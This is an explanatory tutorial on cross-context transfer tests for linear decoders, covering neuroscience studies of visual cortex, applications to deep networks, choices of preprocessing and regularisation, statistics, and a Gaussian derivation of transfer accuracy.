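# Testing whether a deep network's representation tolerates distractors: linear decoders trained in one context and tested in another

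## What the test asks and where it came from

A deep neural network turns an image or a sentence into a decision through a series of layers, each of which recodes the previous layer's output as a long list of numbers. These numbers encode properties of the input that matter for the network's task, along with many that don't. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use a simple experiment to find out how readable the relevant properties remain when the irrelevant ones change. They train a linear classifier to report a relevant property from one layer's numbers, using only inputs that share the same value of some irrelevant property. Then they change the irrelevant property and count how often the classifier is still right. A high score is evidence that the layer encodes the relevant property in much the same way in both situations, while a low score suggests that the encoding has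 changed.

The experiment comes from studies of the visual cortex of monkeys, where researchers faced the same problem with neurons. A monkey recognises a face even though the pattern of light on the monkey's retina changes each time the face moves.

### Reading a property from a layer

In the flanker task, a standard psychological measure of distraction, people see a central arrow surrounded by other arrows and report whether the central one points left or right. The surrounding arrows all point the same way as each other, and their direction is irrelevant to the answer. In 2025 researchers applied the decoder test to deep networks that they had fitted to human behaviour in this task. The direction of the central arrow is the *target variable*, the property that the classifier has to identify. The direction of the surrounding arrows is the *distractor variable*. All the pictures that share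 one value of the distractor variable make up a *context*, so this example has two contexts, one with the surrounding arrows pointing left and one with them pointing right. Pictures within a context can still differ in other ways, such as where the arrows appear on the screen.

When a network receives one of these pictures, each unit in a given layer produces one number, its activation. If the layer has 1,000 units, the numbers fix a point in a space with 1,000 axes, one per unit, just as two coordinates fix a point on a map. A second picture gives a second point. Neuroscientists describe the firing of a population of neurons in the same terms, as DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) do in *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?* for the response to a single view of an object. Distances, directions and flat boundaries work in 1,000 dimensions much as they do in three.

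A *linear decoder* is a classifier that draws one flat boundary through this space. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant that sets the threshold, the decoder computes

f(x) = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and answers "right" when f(x) is above zero and "left" otherwise. Training consists of choosing w and b from labelled examples. The points at which f(x) equals zero form the boundary, called a hyperplane. DiCarlo and colleagues compare the decoder to a neuron one step further on, which sums its weighted inputs and fires if the total is large enough.

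Researchers use only linear decoders because a flexible enough classifier could work out the arrow's direction from the raw pixels, and its success would then reveal little about the layer. A linear decoder can do almost no processing of its own, so it succeeds only where the layer has already made the target variable easy to read.

Training a decoder with 1,000 weights on a few hundred pictures can nearly always find weights that label all of them correctly, even if someone has shuffled the labels beforehand. Experimenters therefore score the decoder on held-out data, which are examples not used in training. They compare the score with the chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 50% for two equally frequent directions and 12.5% for eight equally frequent categories. Accuracy on new pictures from the training context is called *same-context accuracy*, and accuracy in the other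 contexts is called *transfer accuracy*. Neuroscientists often average transfer accuracy over several ways of dividing up the conditions and report the result as cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). A *pooled decoder*, a linear decoder trained on pictures from all the contexts together, provides a useful comparison.

### Selectivity, invariance and tolerance

A layer is *selective* for the target variable if its activations differ between the target's values. Its representation of the target is *invariant* to the distractor variable if it does not change at all when the distractor changes. It is hard for a layer to have both properties at once, though either is easy to achieve alone. The pixels of a photograph are selective for most variables because they differ after almost any change in the scene, and a layer that produced the same numbers for every picture would be invariant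 to everything.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) express these ideas in terms of information theory in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. They measure the *sensitivity* of a neural response r to a feature s as I(s;r)/H(s), where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature before observing the response and I(s;r) is how much of that uncertainty the response removes. The ratio runs from 0, where the response is useless for inferring the feature, to 1, where an observer could infer the feature without error. A response is not invariant to another feature if it still carries information about that feature when s is held fixed.

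They give the example of searching for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one is green, a response to colour will look exactly like a response to ripeness. Adding a variety that can be green when ripe makes it possible to distinguish them, because a neuron that responds only to colour will still respond differently to red and green apples that are equally ripe, but not to ripe and unripe apples of the same colour. The same problem can arise with the arrow display. If the surrounding arrows always pointed the same way as the central one, a decoder could score perfectly by using only the surrounding arrows. The scores mean little unless the distractor varies independently of the target.

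A decoder can transfer well even when the layer it reads is sensitive to the distractor. For example, a layer might have two units, one that follows the central arrow and one that follows the surround. The layer's activations change whenever the surround changes, so the layer is not invariant, and a second decoder could report the surround's direction without error. But a decoder for the central arrow needs only the first unit, so it works equally well in both contexts. This weaker property is called *tolerance*. A representation is tolerant if it changes little enough that the target can still be read in the same way, which is a matter of degree. Transfer accuracy measures tolerance, so even a perfect score doesn't prove invariance.

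*Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (2025) describes recordings from real neurons in V4, an area about halfway along the monkey's visual pathway, where responses rise with both naturalistic texture and contrast. At most recording sites, a change in contrast could cancel the effect of texture, so the response at any one of those sites was ambiguous. But across the population, the experimenters could find the direction in activation space that corresponded to contrast and remove it. A linear decoder could then reliably distinguish low-contrast textures from high-contrast noise.

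The opposite of a tolerant representation is a *context-specific code*, in which different activity patterns carry the target in each context. Suppose a layer has just two units, A and B, with these activations:

| Central arrow | Surrounding arrows | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0 | 0 |
| right | left | 1 | 0 |
| left | right | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 0 | 1 |

A decoder trained on the first two rows learns the rule "answer right if A exceeds 0.5". Unit B is silent during training, so it gets no weight. Same-context accuracy is 100%. In the other context A is always zero, so the decoder answers "left" to every picture and transfer accuracy is 50%, which is chance. The layer still distinguishes left from right in both contexts, since a pooled decoder with the rule "answer right if A plus B exceeds 0.5" gets all four rows correct.

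Transfer is even worse if both units are replaced with a single unit that is active when all the arrows agree. When the surround points left, activity in this unit means that the central arrow points left, so a decoder trained in that context is perfect. When the surround points right, the same activity means that the central arrow points right, so the decoder is always wrong. A unit that followed the central arrow would give 100% accuracy in both contexts. Same-context accuracy of 100% is therefore compatible with transfer accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, and the only way to find out which is to test the decoder in the other context.

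### The experiments on visual cortex

Object recognition in monkeys, and probably in people, depends on a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A neuron early in the chain has a small receptive field, the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can affect it, so shifting an object slightly changes which neurons respond. IT neurons have larger receptive fields and respond to complex shapes.

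Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, ran the test on IT. They showed 77 greyscale objects from eight categories, including toys, foods, faces and vehicles, to two monkeys that only had to keep their gaze still. Using 256 recording sites, a linear classifier identified the category correctly 94% of the time (chance was 12.5%) and the exact object 72% of the time (chance was 1.3%). These figures show selectivity. To test tolerance, the team recorded from 71 further sites while the objects also appeared at half size, at double size and shifted sideways by two or four degrees of visual angle. A classifier trained at one size and position lost less than 10% of its performance at the others. Classifiers could also coarsely read out an object's position and size from the same population, so IT had kept information about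 the distractors while still carrying category in a form that tolerated changes in them.

Two years later, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) explained this combination geometrically in *Untangling invariant object recognition*. All the images that one face can produce as it turns and moves form a continuous curved surface in the space of neural activity. On the retina, two faces' surfaces lie together like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. They do not touch, so the information needed to tell the faces apart is present, but no flat boundary can separate them. On this account, the ventral stream flattens the surfaces and pulls them apart until a linear decoder can separate them, a process the paper calls untangling. DiCarlo and colleagues stress that later areas can only reformat the information about the object that the retina supplies, not add to it.

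DiCarlo and Cox used the picture to argue against a common view of what IT neurons are for. They simulated two versions of IT. In the textbook version, every neuron was selective for identity and perfectly invariant to pose, so each face's surface shrank to a single point. In the other, each neuron had only limited tolerance, yet the two faces' surfaces were flat, separate and aligned with each other. A linear decoder could tell the faces apart in both versions. Only the second also preserved pose, which an animal presumably needs for other purposes, and its neurons were more like real ones, which have limited receptive fields. The simulation shows that such a population is possible but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't explain how a brain could build one from real images. It still makes a good case for testing tolerance at the level of the population, because testing the second version's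 neurons one at a time would have shown only their limited tolerance.

The argument still lacked a direct comparison between two stages of the stream. Rust and DiCarlo (2010) supplied one for V4 and IT in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*. They measured how well the population activity in each area discriminated between images and how well it generalised across them. The two areas performed about equally well on natural images, but two further comparisons separated them. One used versions of the images scrambled by a controlled statistical procedure. The IT population was far more sensitive to the scrambling than the V4 population, which suggests that IT is more selective for particular conjunctions of visual features. In both areas, this sensitivity rose in proportion to receptive field size.

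The other comparison tested tolerance, and the IT population was better than V4 at discriminating between objects across changes in position, size and surrounding context. Rust and DiCarlo traced this advantage to two differences in single neurons. IT neurons reacted less to the transformations themselves, partly because their receptive fields were larger, and they better preserved their order of preference among objects. For example, a neuron that fires most for a face, less for a car and least for a chair may fire more weakly for all three when they move away from its preferred position. If the ranking survives, the neuron still contributes usefully to a decoder trained with the objects at another position. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* similarly defines tolerance as the degree to which a neuron preserves its shape preferences across size, position and orientation.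 By that definition, the more selective neurons were also more tolerant, contrary to the idea that a neuron must trade one property for the other.

A study in rats separates the pooled decoder from the transfer test most clearly. In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017) recorded from 26 lightly anaesthetised rats, in V1 and the neighbouring areas LM, LI and LL (listed by increasing distance from V1). They obtained 771 usable units, some single neurons and some small clusters. The stimuli were 380 views of ten objects, varying in position, size, rotation and brightness, and each view appeared about 26 times on average.

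The team then put two questions to populations of 96 units from each area. For linear separability they trained a decoder to tell two objects apart using responses to all the views of both, and tested it on held-out responses to the same views. This is a pooled decoder. For generalisation they trained on one view of each object and tested on the others, which is a transfer test with a single view as the training context. LL came out ahead on both:

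| Area | Pooled decoder | Trained on one view, tested on others |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | about 66% | barely above 50% |
| LM | about 59% | barely above 50% |
| LI | about 68% | barely above 50% |
| LL | about 76% | close to 60% |

Chance is 50%. Pooled decoders worked reasonably well in V1 and LI, but transferred decoders hardly worked at all. Even in LL, the best area, accuracy lost most of its margin over chance when the decoder was transferred. Accuracy near 60% is modest, but the test was very demanding, because the decoder learned from only one view of each object and had to cope with many others that differed along several dimensions. As a check, the experimenters mixed the views of two objects into arbitrary groups and trained pooled decoders to tell the groups apart. Performance was barely above chance in every area, so the decoders in the main analysis depended on how the areas organise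 views by object.

The percentages come from only three pairs of objects, because Tafazoli and colleagues kept only pairs that were closely matched in brightness at the neurons' receptive fields. V1 neurons respond strongly to brightness. If one object is brighter than another in nearly all of its views, a neuron that responds only to brightness can tell the two apart across changes of position and size, and it will look tolerant. Tafazoli and colleagues considered this an artefact of the limited range of views an experiment can include, because in natural conditions an object's brightness varies far too much to identify it. When they relaxed the criterion, 23 pairs qualified and V1's scores rose to the level of LI's. LL's scores barely depended on the matching. The ranking of LL above the other areas is thus fairly secure, but V1's apparent tolerance depends a good deal on which objects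 the experimenter chooses.

The rat team also trained single-neuron decoders to tell two objects apart at one position, then tested them at positions further and further away. As the distance grew, performance stayed stable in LL and fell most steeply in V1. A transfer score therefore depends on the training and test conditions as well as the brain area, and a small change in the distractor is an easier test than a large one.

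### From neurons to network units

Most of the difficulties in these experiments come from working with living tissue. Hung and colleagues recorded from their sites one after another and had to assume that the sites were independent in order to combine them into a population. Tafazoli and colleagues sampled a few hundred units per area at most, repeated every image many times because neurons are noisy, and anaesthetised the rats partly to keep the recordings stable for long enough. Limited recording time also restricts the number of views, and with few views, differences in brightness can be mistaken for differences in identity.

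In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit in every layer for as many images as the computer has time to process, and the same image gives the same activations each time unless the network contains a deliberate source of randomness. DiCarlo and Cox had already proposed that comparisons between models and brains should look at how far each stage untangles objects, because predictions about single neurons don't constrain the models enough. Networks also make it practical to control the stimuli completely. A program can draw thousands of arrow displays in which the surround reverses while the central arrow, its position and the overall brightness stay exactly the same.

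## Running the test, from activations to a score

To test one layer of a network with the arrow displays, the experimenter:

1. draws pictures for every combination of target value and distractor value, and varies everything else at random;
2. feeds the pictures to the network and records the layer's activations;
3. turns the activations for each picture into a single list of numbers;
4. rescales the numbers so that every unit varies over a similar range;
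5. trains a linear decoder to report the target, using some of the pictures from one context;
6. scores the decoder on the remaining pictures from that context and on pictures from the other contexts;
7. repeats steps 5 and 6 with each context in turn as the training context, and averages the scores.

Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used essentially this procedure in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, applying it to the networks they had fitted to people's behaviour in the flanker task. Most of the steps involve a choice, and at some steps a single choice can move a layer's score from chance to 100%.

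### Choosing the pictures

The grid of combinations in step 1 should have no gaps. Suppose the arrows can point in four directions and the experimenter leaves out the displays in which they all point the same way. A decoder trained with the surround pointing left then gets no examples of a central arrow pointing left. It can't learn to give that answer in the other contexts, so its transfer accuracy is capped well below 100% however the layer encodes direction.

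Showing that two categories are separable requires testing the decoder on new pictures, not just on new recordings of responses to the training pictures. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, would expect a decoder trained on some photographs of cats and dogs to succeed on fresh recordings of responses to those photographs, even in the retina, where responses to the two categories are heavily tangled. A transfer test can have a milder form of this problem if the experimenter just shifts the training photographs sideways, because the animals are still the same. Testing on new animals in both the original and shifted positions is safer, because the same-context and transfer tests then differ only in the shift.

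The size of the change in the distractor matters too. In the rat experiments, decoders did worse at more distant positions. Shifts and rotations must therefore be made comparable before anyone can say that a layer tolerates shifts better. Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, balanced the image changes across size, position and rotation. IT neurons still generalised more strongly, and sooner after the image appeared, across size and position than across rotation. Deep networks showed a similar ordering, but low-level visual representations did not.

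### The train-test matrix

Let Acc(i → j) be the accuracy in context j of a decoder trained in context i:

Acc(i → j) = (correct answers on test pictures from context j) / (test pictures from context j)

With K contexts there are K² of these numbers. They form a matrix with a row for each training context and a column for each test context. Same-context accuracy is the average of the diagonal, and transfer accuracy is the average of everything else:

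same-context accuracy = (1/K) Σᵢ Acc(i → i)

transfer accuracy = (1/(K(K − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Acc(i → j)

A pooled decoder adds one more row, Acc(all → j), whose average is pooled-decoder accuracy.

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, whose activations are both 0 when the central arrow points left. When the central arrow points right, A is 1 in both contexts, but B is 2 if the surround points left and 0 if the surround points right. The decoder is a *support vector machine* (SVM), the most common choice in this work, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Trained with the surround pointing left, it outputs "right" if A + 2B exceeds 2.5. That sum never exceeds 1 in the other context, so the decoder always outputs "left" there. Trained with the surround pointing right, it outputs "right" if A exceeds 0.5, which is correct in both contexts.

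| Trained with | Tested with surround left | Tested with surround right |
|---|---|---|
| surround left | 100% | 50% |
| surround right | 100% | 100% |
| both (pooled) | 100% | 100% |

Same-context and pooled-decoder accuracy are both 100%. Transfer accuracy averages 75%, but neither of the two transfers has that accuracy, which is the main reason to publish the matrix along with the average.

The tutorial for NeuroDecodeR, a software package for analysing neural recordings, shows a matrix of decoding accuracies computed from the responses of 132 sites in a monkey's IT to seven objects. Each object was shown at an upper, a middle and a lower position, so the matrix covers nine combinations of training and test position. Accuracy is always highest when the two positions match, but it is still well above the chance level of one in seven when they differ. The software draws training and test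 data from different trials even when the positions match, so the diagonal is comparable with the other cells.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments*, turned the gap itself into a measure. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex of mice that either ran through a T-shaped maze for water or explored it freely, and asked whether the neurons encoded the animal's location in the same way. A tempting shortcut would be to train one decoder in each context and compare the two on the same test set. But two decoders trained on different samples always differ a little by luck, and with enough test data even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Chen and colleagues instead scored each decoder in both contexts and computed

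D = ½ [Acc(1 → 1) + Acc(2 → 2) − Acc(1 → 2) − Acc(2 → 1)]

which is same-context accuracy minus transfer accuracy. If the code is the same in both contexts, D should be zero apart from sampling error. The mice's code for location turned out to differ between the task and free exploration. In the two-unit example above, D is 25 percentage points.

### Dividing up the contexts

When the distractor has only two values, the experimenter can only train on one, test on the other and then swap them. Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers (2025), in *Mapping object space dimensions*, did this with EEG recordings from 20 people viewing pictures of objects. They trained a decoder to distinguish animate from inanimate objects using only stubby ones, tested it on spiky ones, reversed the roles and averaged the two results. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*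 (2023) describes a similar test in which the context is the side of presentation. The experimenters train an SVM to separate high from low value on 90% of the left-hand trials, then score it on the remaining 10% and on all the right-hand trials. With this split, the same-context score rests on far fewer trials than the transfer score, so it is less certain.

With three or more values, an experimenter can train on one value and test on all the others together, as Jaffe and colleagues did, or train on all but one value and test on the one left out. In the NeuroDecodeR tutorial, for example, a decoder trained on the upper and middle positions was right 84% of the time at the lower one.

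Leaving one value out is usually an easier test than training on one value, because the training pictures already include some variation in the distractor. The decoder tends to give less weight to a unit that carries the target in only some of the training contexts than to units that carry it in all of them, which is why the pooled decoder in the example above ignored unit B. A good score then shows that a code common to several contexts extends to another one, but not that a decoder trained in any single context would have transferred. Leaving one value out also provides more training data. With seven contexts of equal size, the decoder gets six times as many training pictures as it would from one context. For both reasons, scores from the two designs are not comparable.

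A pairwise design trains a decoder on one value of the distractor and tests it separately on each of the others, which fills in the whole matrix. It suits distractors whose values have a natural order, such as position, because the experimenter can see whether accuracy falls with distance. If accuracy were averaged over all the other positions, a layer that transfers perfectly to near positions and not at all to far ones could get the same score as a layer that transfers moderately well everywhere.

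### Why transfer can work better in one direction

In the two-unit example, the decoder trained in one context transferred perfectly and the decoder trained in the other did not transfer at all. Neuroscientists have often seen milder asymmetries. In one experiment on numbers, decoders trained on brain scans transferred from digits to dots but not the reverse, and the researchers took this as support for a theory in which only some of the neurons that respond to quantities of dots also respond to digits.

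van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, showed that there can be a much duller explanation. They simulated brain scans of a patch of 900 voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. Of these, 392 responded to the stimuli, half of them more strongly to one stimulus and half more strongly to the other. The pattern was identical in two simulated datasets, and only the amount of noise differed. Training on the noisier dataset and testing on the cleaner one gave better results than the reverse, by more than ten percentage points when the difference in noise was large. They found the same asymmetry with two kinds of linear decoder.

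A decoder trained on noisy data can score higher on clean data than on noisy data. Clean test examples lie far from the boundary, so a slightly wrong boundary still classifies them correctly. Noisy examples are scattered close to it, and some fall on the wrong side whatever the decoder. A fair reference for Acc(i → j) is therefore Acc(j → j), which uses the same test context, and not only Acc(i → i). Chen and colleagues' measure avoids the choice of reference, because D includes both directions and so has the same value with either one.

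A second set of simulations produced the asymmetry with equal noise. Here the informative voxels in one dataset were a subset of those in the other. Decoders trained on the dataset with fewer informative voxels transferred better, because the voxels they relied on were also informative in the other dataset. Decoders trained on the dataset with more informative voxels gave weight to some that carried only noise in the other. The theory about numbers could therefore be right, but van den Hurk and Op de Beeck argue that an asymmetry supports such a theory only if the noise levels are similar.

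Most networks have no noise in this sense. Differences between pictures in the same context play a similar part, so a context in which the arrows appear all over the screen may behave like a noisy dataset. Asymmetry can also arise with no scatter at all, as in the two-unit example. *Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech* (2026) gives a simple linear account of how. It treats brain activity during imagined speech as a single planning component P, activity during mimed speech as P + M, and activity during vocalised speech as P + M + V. If G is the set of weights that a decoder learned from mimed speech, its output for vocalised speech is

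G(P + M + V) = G(P + M) + GV

which is the output it was trained to give plus a disturbance GV. The disturbance is small if V lies in directions that the decoder ignores. Applied to imagined speech, the same decoder loses GM, which it may have depended on. A decoder trained on imagined speech never depended on M in the first place, and M harms it only by overlapping with the directions it uses.

Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, recommended reporting results for both directions to prevent researchers from picking the better one. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck agree that researchers should report both, but would base the conclusion on the better direction. That is reasonable for testing whether two contexts share any code at all, but it is a poor rule for measuring how tolerant a layer is, since it would give the two-unit layer 100% and hide the decoder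 that failed completely.

### Preparing the activations

Most vision networks begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters at every location in the picture, and each filter, or channel, produces a map of where the pattern it detects occurs. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Cheon, Baek and Paik, 2022) studied AlexNet, an image classifier whose last convolutional layer has 256 channels. Each channel's map is 13 by 13, so the layer produces 43,264 activations for each picture. The experimenter can keep them all or summarise each map with one number. Jaffe and colleagues took the maximum of each map, which would reduce AlexNet's layer to 256 numbers.

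Taking the maximum of each filter's map can add position tolerance that the layer lacks. If a filter detects left-pointing arrows, its map has a peak wherever such an arrow appears. A decoder trained on the full map with the arrow on one side of the screen puts its weight on the units for that side, and fails when the arrow moves to the other. The maximum is the same in both cases, so a decoder trained on it transfers perfectly. A high score for position is therefore weak evidence that the layer itself tolerates changes in position.

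Taking each channel's maximum can also destroy tolerance that the layer has. Suppose a layer has one channel for left-pointing arrows and one for right-pointing arrows, and each picture shows a central arrow surrounded by four others in fixed positions. When the surround points right, only the units at the centre differ between training pictures, so a decoder trained on the full maps relies on them and is equally accurate when the surround reverses. A decoder trained on the maxima in the same context learns to answer "left" whenever the left channel is active. When the surround points left, that channel is always active, so the decoder always answers "left" and transfer accuracy is 50%. Running the test on both the full maps and the maxima shows how much of a score depends on this step.

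Adding up each map also gives 50% here, but for another reason. The two channel totals, L and R, count the arrows pointing left and right. With the surround pointing right, L − R is −3 if the central arrow points left and −5 if it points right, so the decoder answers "left" above −4. With the surround pointing left, L − R is 5 or 3, so the decoder always answers "left". The central arrow still changes L − R in the same direction and by the same amount, but both values are 8 higher. This is a *threshold shift*, a displacement between contexts that leaves the decoder's threshold in the wrong place.

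The rescaling method in step 4 determines whether the shift affects the score. The usual method, *standardising*, subtracts a unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the mean and standard deviation come from the training context, or from all the contexts together, every picture gets the same transformation and the shift remains. If the experimenter standardises each context separately, the shift disappears. The means of L − R in the two contexts are −4 and 4, so after subtraction the values are 1 and −1 in both, and transfer accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. Dividing by each context's own standard deviation also removes differences in the overall strength of the responses.

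Both methods are valid, but they measure different things. Standardising each context separately helps show whether the target varies along the same direction in every context. It also gives the decoder help that the network's next layer does not get, since that layer applies the same weights to all pictures and has no label for their context. A test of whether a fixed readout would work should therefore leave the shift in. Separate standardising also requires balanced classes. If 90% of the central arrows in the second context pointed left, the mean of L − R there would be 4.8 instead of 4, and the left-pointing displays would be only 0.2 above the threshold.

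### Fitting the decoder

When a layer has more units than there are training pictures, many different sets of weights classify the training pictures perfectly. They can agree on new pictures from the same context and disagree completely in another. *Regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, determines which set the experimenter gets. A common form of the SVM minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σₙ max(0, 1 − yₙ f(xₙ))²

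where yₙ is 1 or −1 according to the correct answer for picture n, and f is the decoder's weighted sum. The first term penalises large weights and the second penalises training pictures that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. A small C makes the penalty on weights dominate. Jaffe and colleagues left C at 1, the default in their software.

This penalty favours units with large activations, because they can change the sum with small weights. Unit B in the earlier example got twice the weight of unit A only because its activations were twice as large, and B was the unit that failed in the other context. Standardising reduces the problem but does not solve it, because the units that best separate the classes in one context need not work in both. Kaplan and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason a study of memory found no transfer in either direction between two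 recall tasks. The study's regularised decoder may have given little weight to voxels that carried information in both tasks, because other voxels were more useful within a single task.

Selecting a subset of units before training carries the same risk to a greater degree. Kaplan and colleagues recommend choosing units that respond in both contexts. The natural way to set C is to choose the value with the best same-context accuracy on held-out pictures. Choosing it by transfer accuracy would turn the test contexts into training data. If transfer accuracy varies a lot across values of C that all give good same-context accuracy, the score depends as much on the decoder as on the layer.

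A context with few training pictures gives a weaker decoder, so its whole row of the matrix will be low, and a reader could mistake this for a property of the code. If the classes are unequal, a decoder can also score well by giving the most common answer. Chen and colleagues faced both problems because their mice chose where to go and for how long. They discarded data at random until each location had the same number of examples in every dataset compared. They also separated the data by running direction, which might itself have changed the code. Experimenters can more easily draw equal numbers from the start with artificial displays, but those who use pictures from a real game or a photograph collection need the same precautions.

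### Baselines and significance

A high transfer score means little if a linear decoder of the raw pixels would score just as high. In *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021) examined a task in which rats learned to distinguish two objects at 14 combinations of size and rotation and then recognised them at 40 new ones. A linear decoder of the raw pixels, trained on the same 14 combinations, scored 93% on those and 89% on the new ones, so the rats' success was weaker evidence of sophisticated object vision than it had seemed. Decoding from the first convolutional layer of two standard networks was already close to perfect. On a test this easy, a score of 95% from a deep layer would reveal almost nothing about what the preceding layers had done.

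An untrained network is a second baseline, which shows how much of the tolerance comes from the architecture alone. Cheon and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and trained an SVM to detect a type of object, such as a toilet, from its last convolutional layer. Although the training images showed the objects only from the front, the SVM could detect them in images whose viewpoints varied over a range of 180 degrees. It did as well with a small set of viewpoint-invariant units as with the whole layer, and with those units, training the SVM on many viewpoints brought no significant improvement. Part of a trained network's tolerance may therefore predate its training, so the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores is a better measure of what training added than the trained network's score alone.

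To test a transfer score statistically, experimenters usually shuffle the target labels in the training context, train a new decoder, measure its transfer accuracy, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. This gives the range of scores to expect when the labels are unrelated to the activations. If the experimenters selected units first, Kaplan and colleagues advise repeating the selection for every shuffle, so that the shuffled scores include any advantage it brings.

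The test should look for unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports an example from recordings of human neurons. A decoder trained to tell whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right scored 73% on the position of the prey the person had chosen, and 32% on the position of the prey they had not chosen. Both scores were far outside the range of the shuffled scores. Since chance is 50%, a score of 32% means that the neurons carried the unchosen prey's position in a related way, but with left and right reversed. A test for high scores alone would have classed this result as a failure to transfer.

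Beating the shuffled scores shows that there was some transfer, but not that it was complete. Completeness is judged against same-context accuracy, which Kaplan and colleagues describe as a "soft ceiling". Chen and colleagues test whether D is larger than zero by dividing it by a deliberately cautious estimate of its standard error and comparing the result with a normal distribution. A layer can easily pass both tests if its transfer is well above chance but well below the same-context level.

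Both tests treat pictures as the sample, which is a problem for claims about networks in general. If a decoder is right on 60% of 5,000 test pictures, the standard error is only 0.7 percentage points, but this measures the uncertainty about one network. Testing more pictures doesn't reduce the variation between networks. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* reports that networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights end up with significantly different internal representations, and that these differences are about as large as those caused by training on images with different statistics.

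The remedy is to train several networks and treat each one's transfer score as one data point. Cheon and colleagues used 20 random networks, and Jaffe and colleagues 75, one for each person whose behaviour they modelled. The cells of a single network's matrix cannot be treated as independent data points, because they share decoders and test pictures, so their values tend to rise and fall together.

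## Why a decoder transfers: the geometry

The arrow displays come in four kinds, one for each combination of central and surrounding direction. Averaging a layer's activations over all displays of each kind gives four points in activation space. Whether a decoder trained in one context works in the other depends on how these points are arranged and how widely the activations for individual displays scatter around them. If the scatter has a simple shape, transfer accuracy can be calculated with a few lines of algebra.

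### Four means and three vectors

Let y stand for the central arrow, with y = 1 for right and y = −1 for left, and let c stand for the surround in the same way. Take the average of the four means as the origin. The mean activation for each kind of display is then

mean(y, c) = ys + cd + ycq

where s, d and q are vectors with one entry per unit. The vector s is the effect of the target variable, averaged over the two contexts, and d is the effect of the distractor variable, averaged over the two targets. The vector q is their interaction, the part of the target's effect that reverses when the surround reverses. Any four means fit this form exactly, so it assumes nothing about the layer. Setting c to 1 and then to −1 gives:

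| Context | Midpoint of the two means | From the midpoint to the mean for "right" |
|---|---|---|
| surround right (c = 1) | d | s + q |
| surround left (c = −1) | −d | s − q |

The last column is the coding axis in each context.

Now suppose that each display's activations differ from their mean by a random amount e, which is Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ in every direction and for all four kinds of display. In a network without noise, e stands for the differences between displays of the same kind, such as the position of the arrows. The best linear decoder for one context then has its boundary halfway between the two means, at right angles to the line joining them. Trained with the surround pointing right, it has weights w = s + q and computes

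f(x) = w · (x − d)

It answers "right" when f(x) is positive. A new display from the same context with a right-pointing central arrow has x = d + w + e, so f(x) = |w|² + w · e. The term w · e is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ|w|, so the answer is correct with probability Φ(|w|²/(σ|w|)). Displays with a left-pointing central arrow give the same value by symmetry, and therefore

same-context accuracy = Φ(|w|/σ)

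Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. It is 50% at t = 0, 84% at t = 1 and 98% at t = 2.

### The same weights in the other context

When the surround points left, a display has x = −d + y(s − q) + e. The decoder keeps its weights and its threshold, so its output is

f(x) = w · (−d + y(s − q) + e − d)

= y(s + q) · (s − q) − 2w · d + w · e

= yA − 2D + w · e

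with A = |s|² − |q|² and D = w · d. The cross terms in (s + q) · (s − q) cancel, which is why A contains only the two squared lengths.

If the central arrow points right, the answer is correct when A − 2D + w · e is above zero, which has probability Φ((A − 2D)/(σ|w|)). If it points left, the answer is correct when −A − 2D + w · e is below zero, which has probability Φ((A + 2D)/(σ|w|)). With equal numbers of each,

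transfer accuracy = ½[Φ((A − 2D)/(σ|w|)) + Φ((A + 2D)/(σ|w|))]

The expression is the same for training with the surround pointing left and testing with it pointing right, except that w becomes s − q and D is recalculated from the new w. A is the same in both directions, so any asymmetry must come from |w| and D. For example, in the two-unit layer where transfer worked in only one direction, the failed decoder put most of its weight on a unit that also responded to the surround, which made D large.

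### What the formula requires

A is the product of the lengths of the two coding axes and the cosine of the angle θ between them. It is positive when θ is less than 90°, zero when θ is 90° and negative when θ is greater than 90°. D measures the threshold shift. The midpoints of the two contexts lie 2D/|w| apart along the decoder's coding axis.

With no threshold shift, the formula reduces to

transfer accuracy = Φ(|s − q| cos θ / σ)

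A decoder trained in the test context itself would score Φ(|s − q|/σ), so the only loss from transfer is the factor cos θ. An angle of 30 degrees removes 13% of the margin, and 60 degrees removes half. A threshold shift instead raises accuracy for one answer and lowers it for the other. When 2|D| is much larger than both |A| and the scatter σ|w|, the decoder gives nearly every display the same answer and scores about 50%. Subtracting each context's mean activations before testing sets D to zero, which is how standardising the contexts separately corrects a threshold shift.

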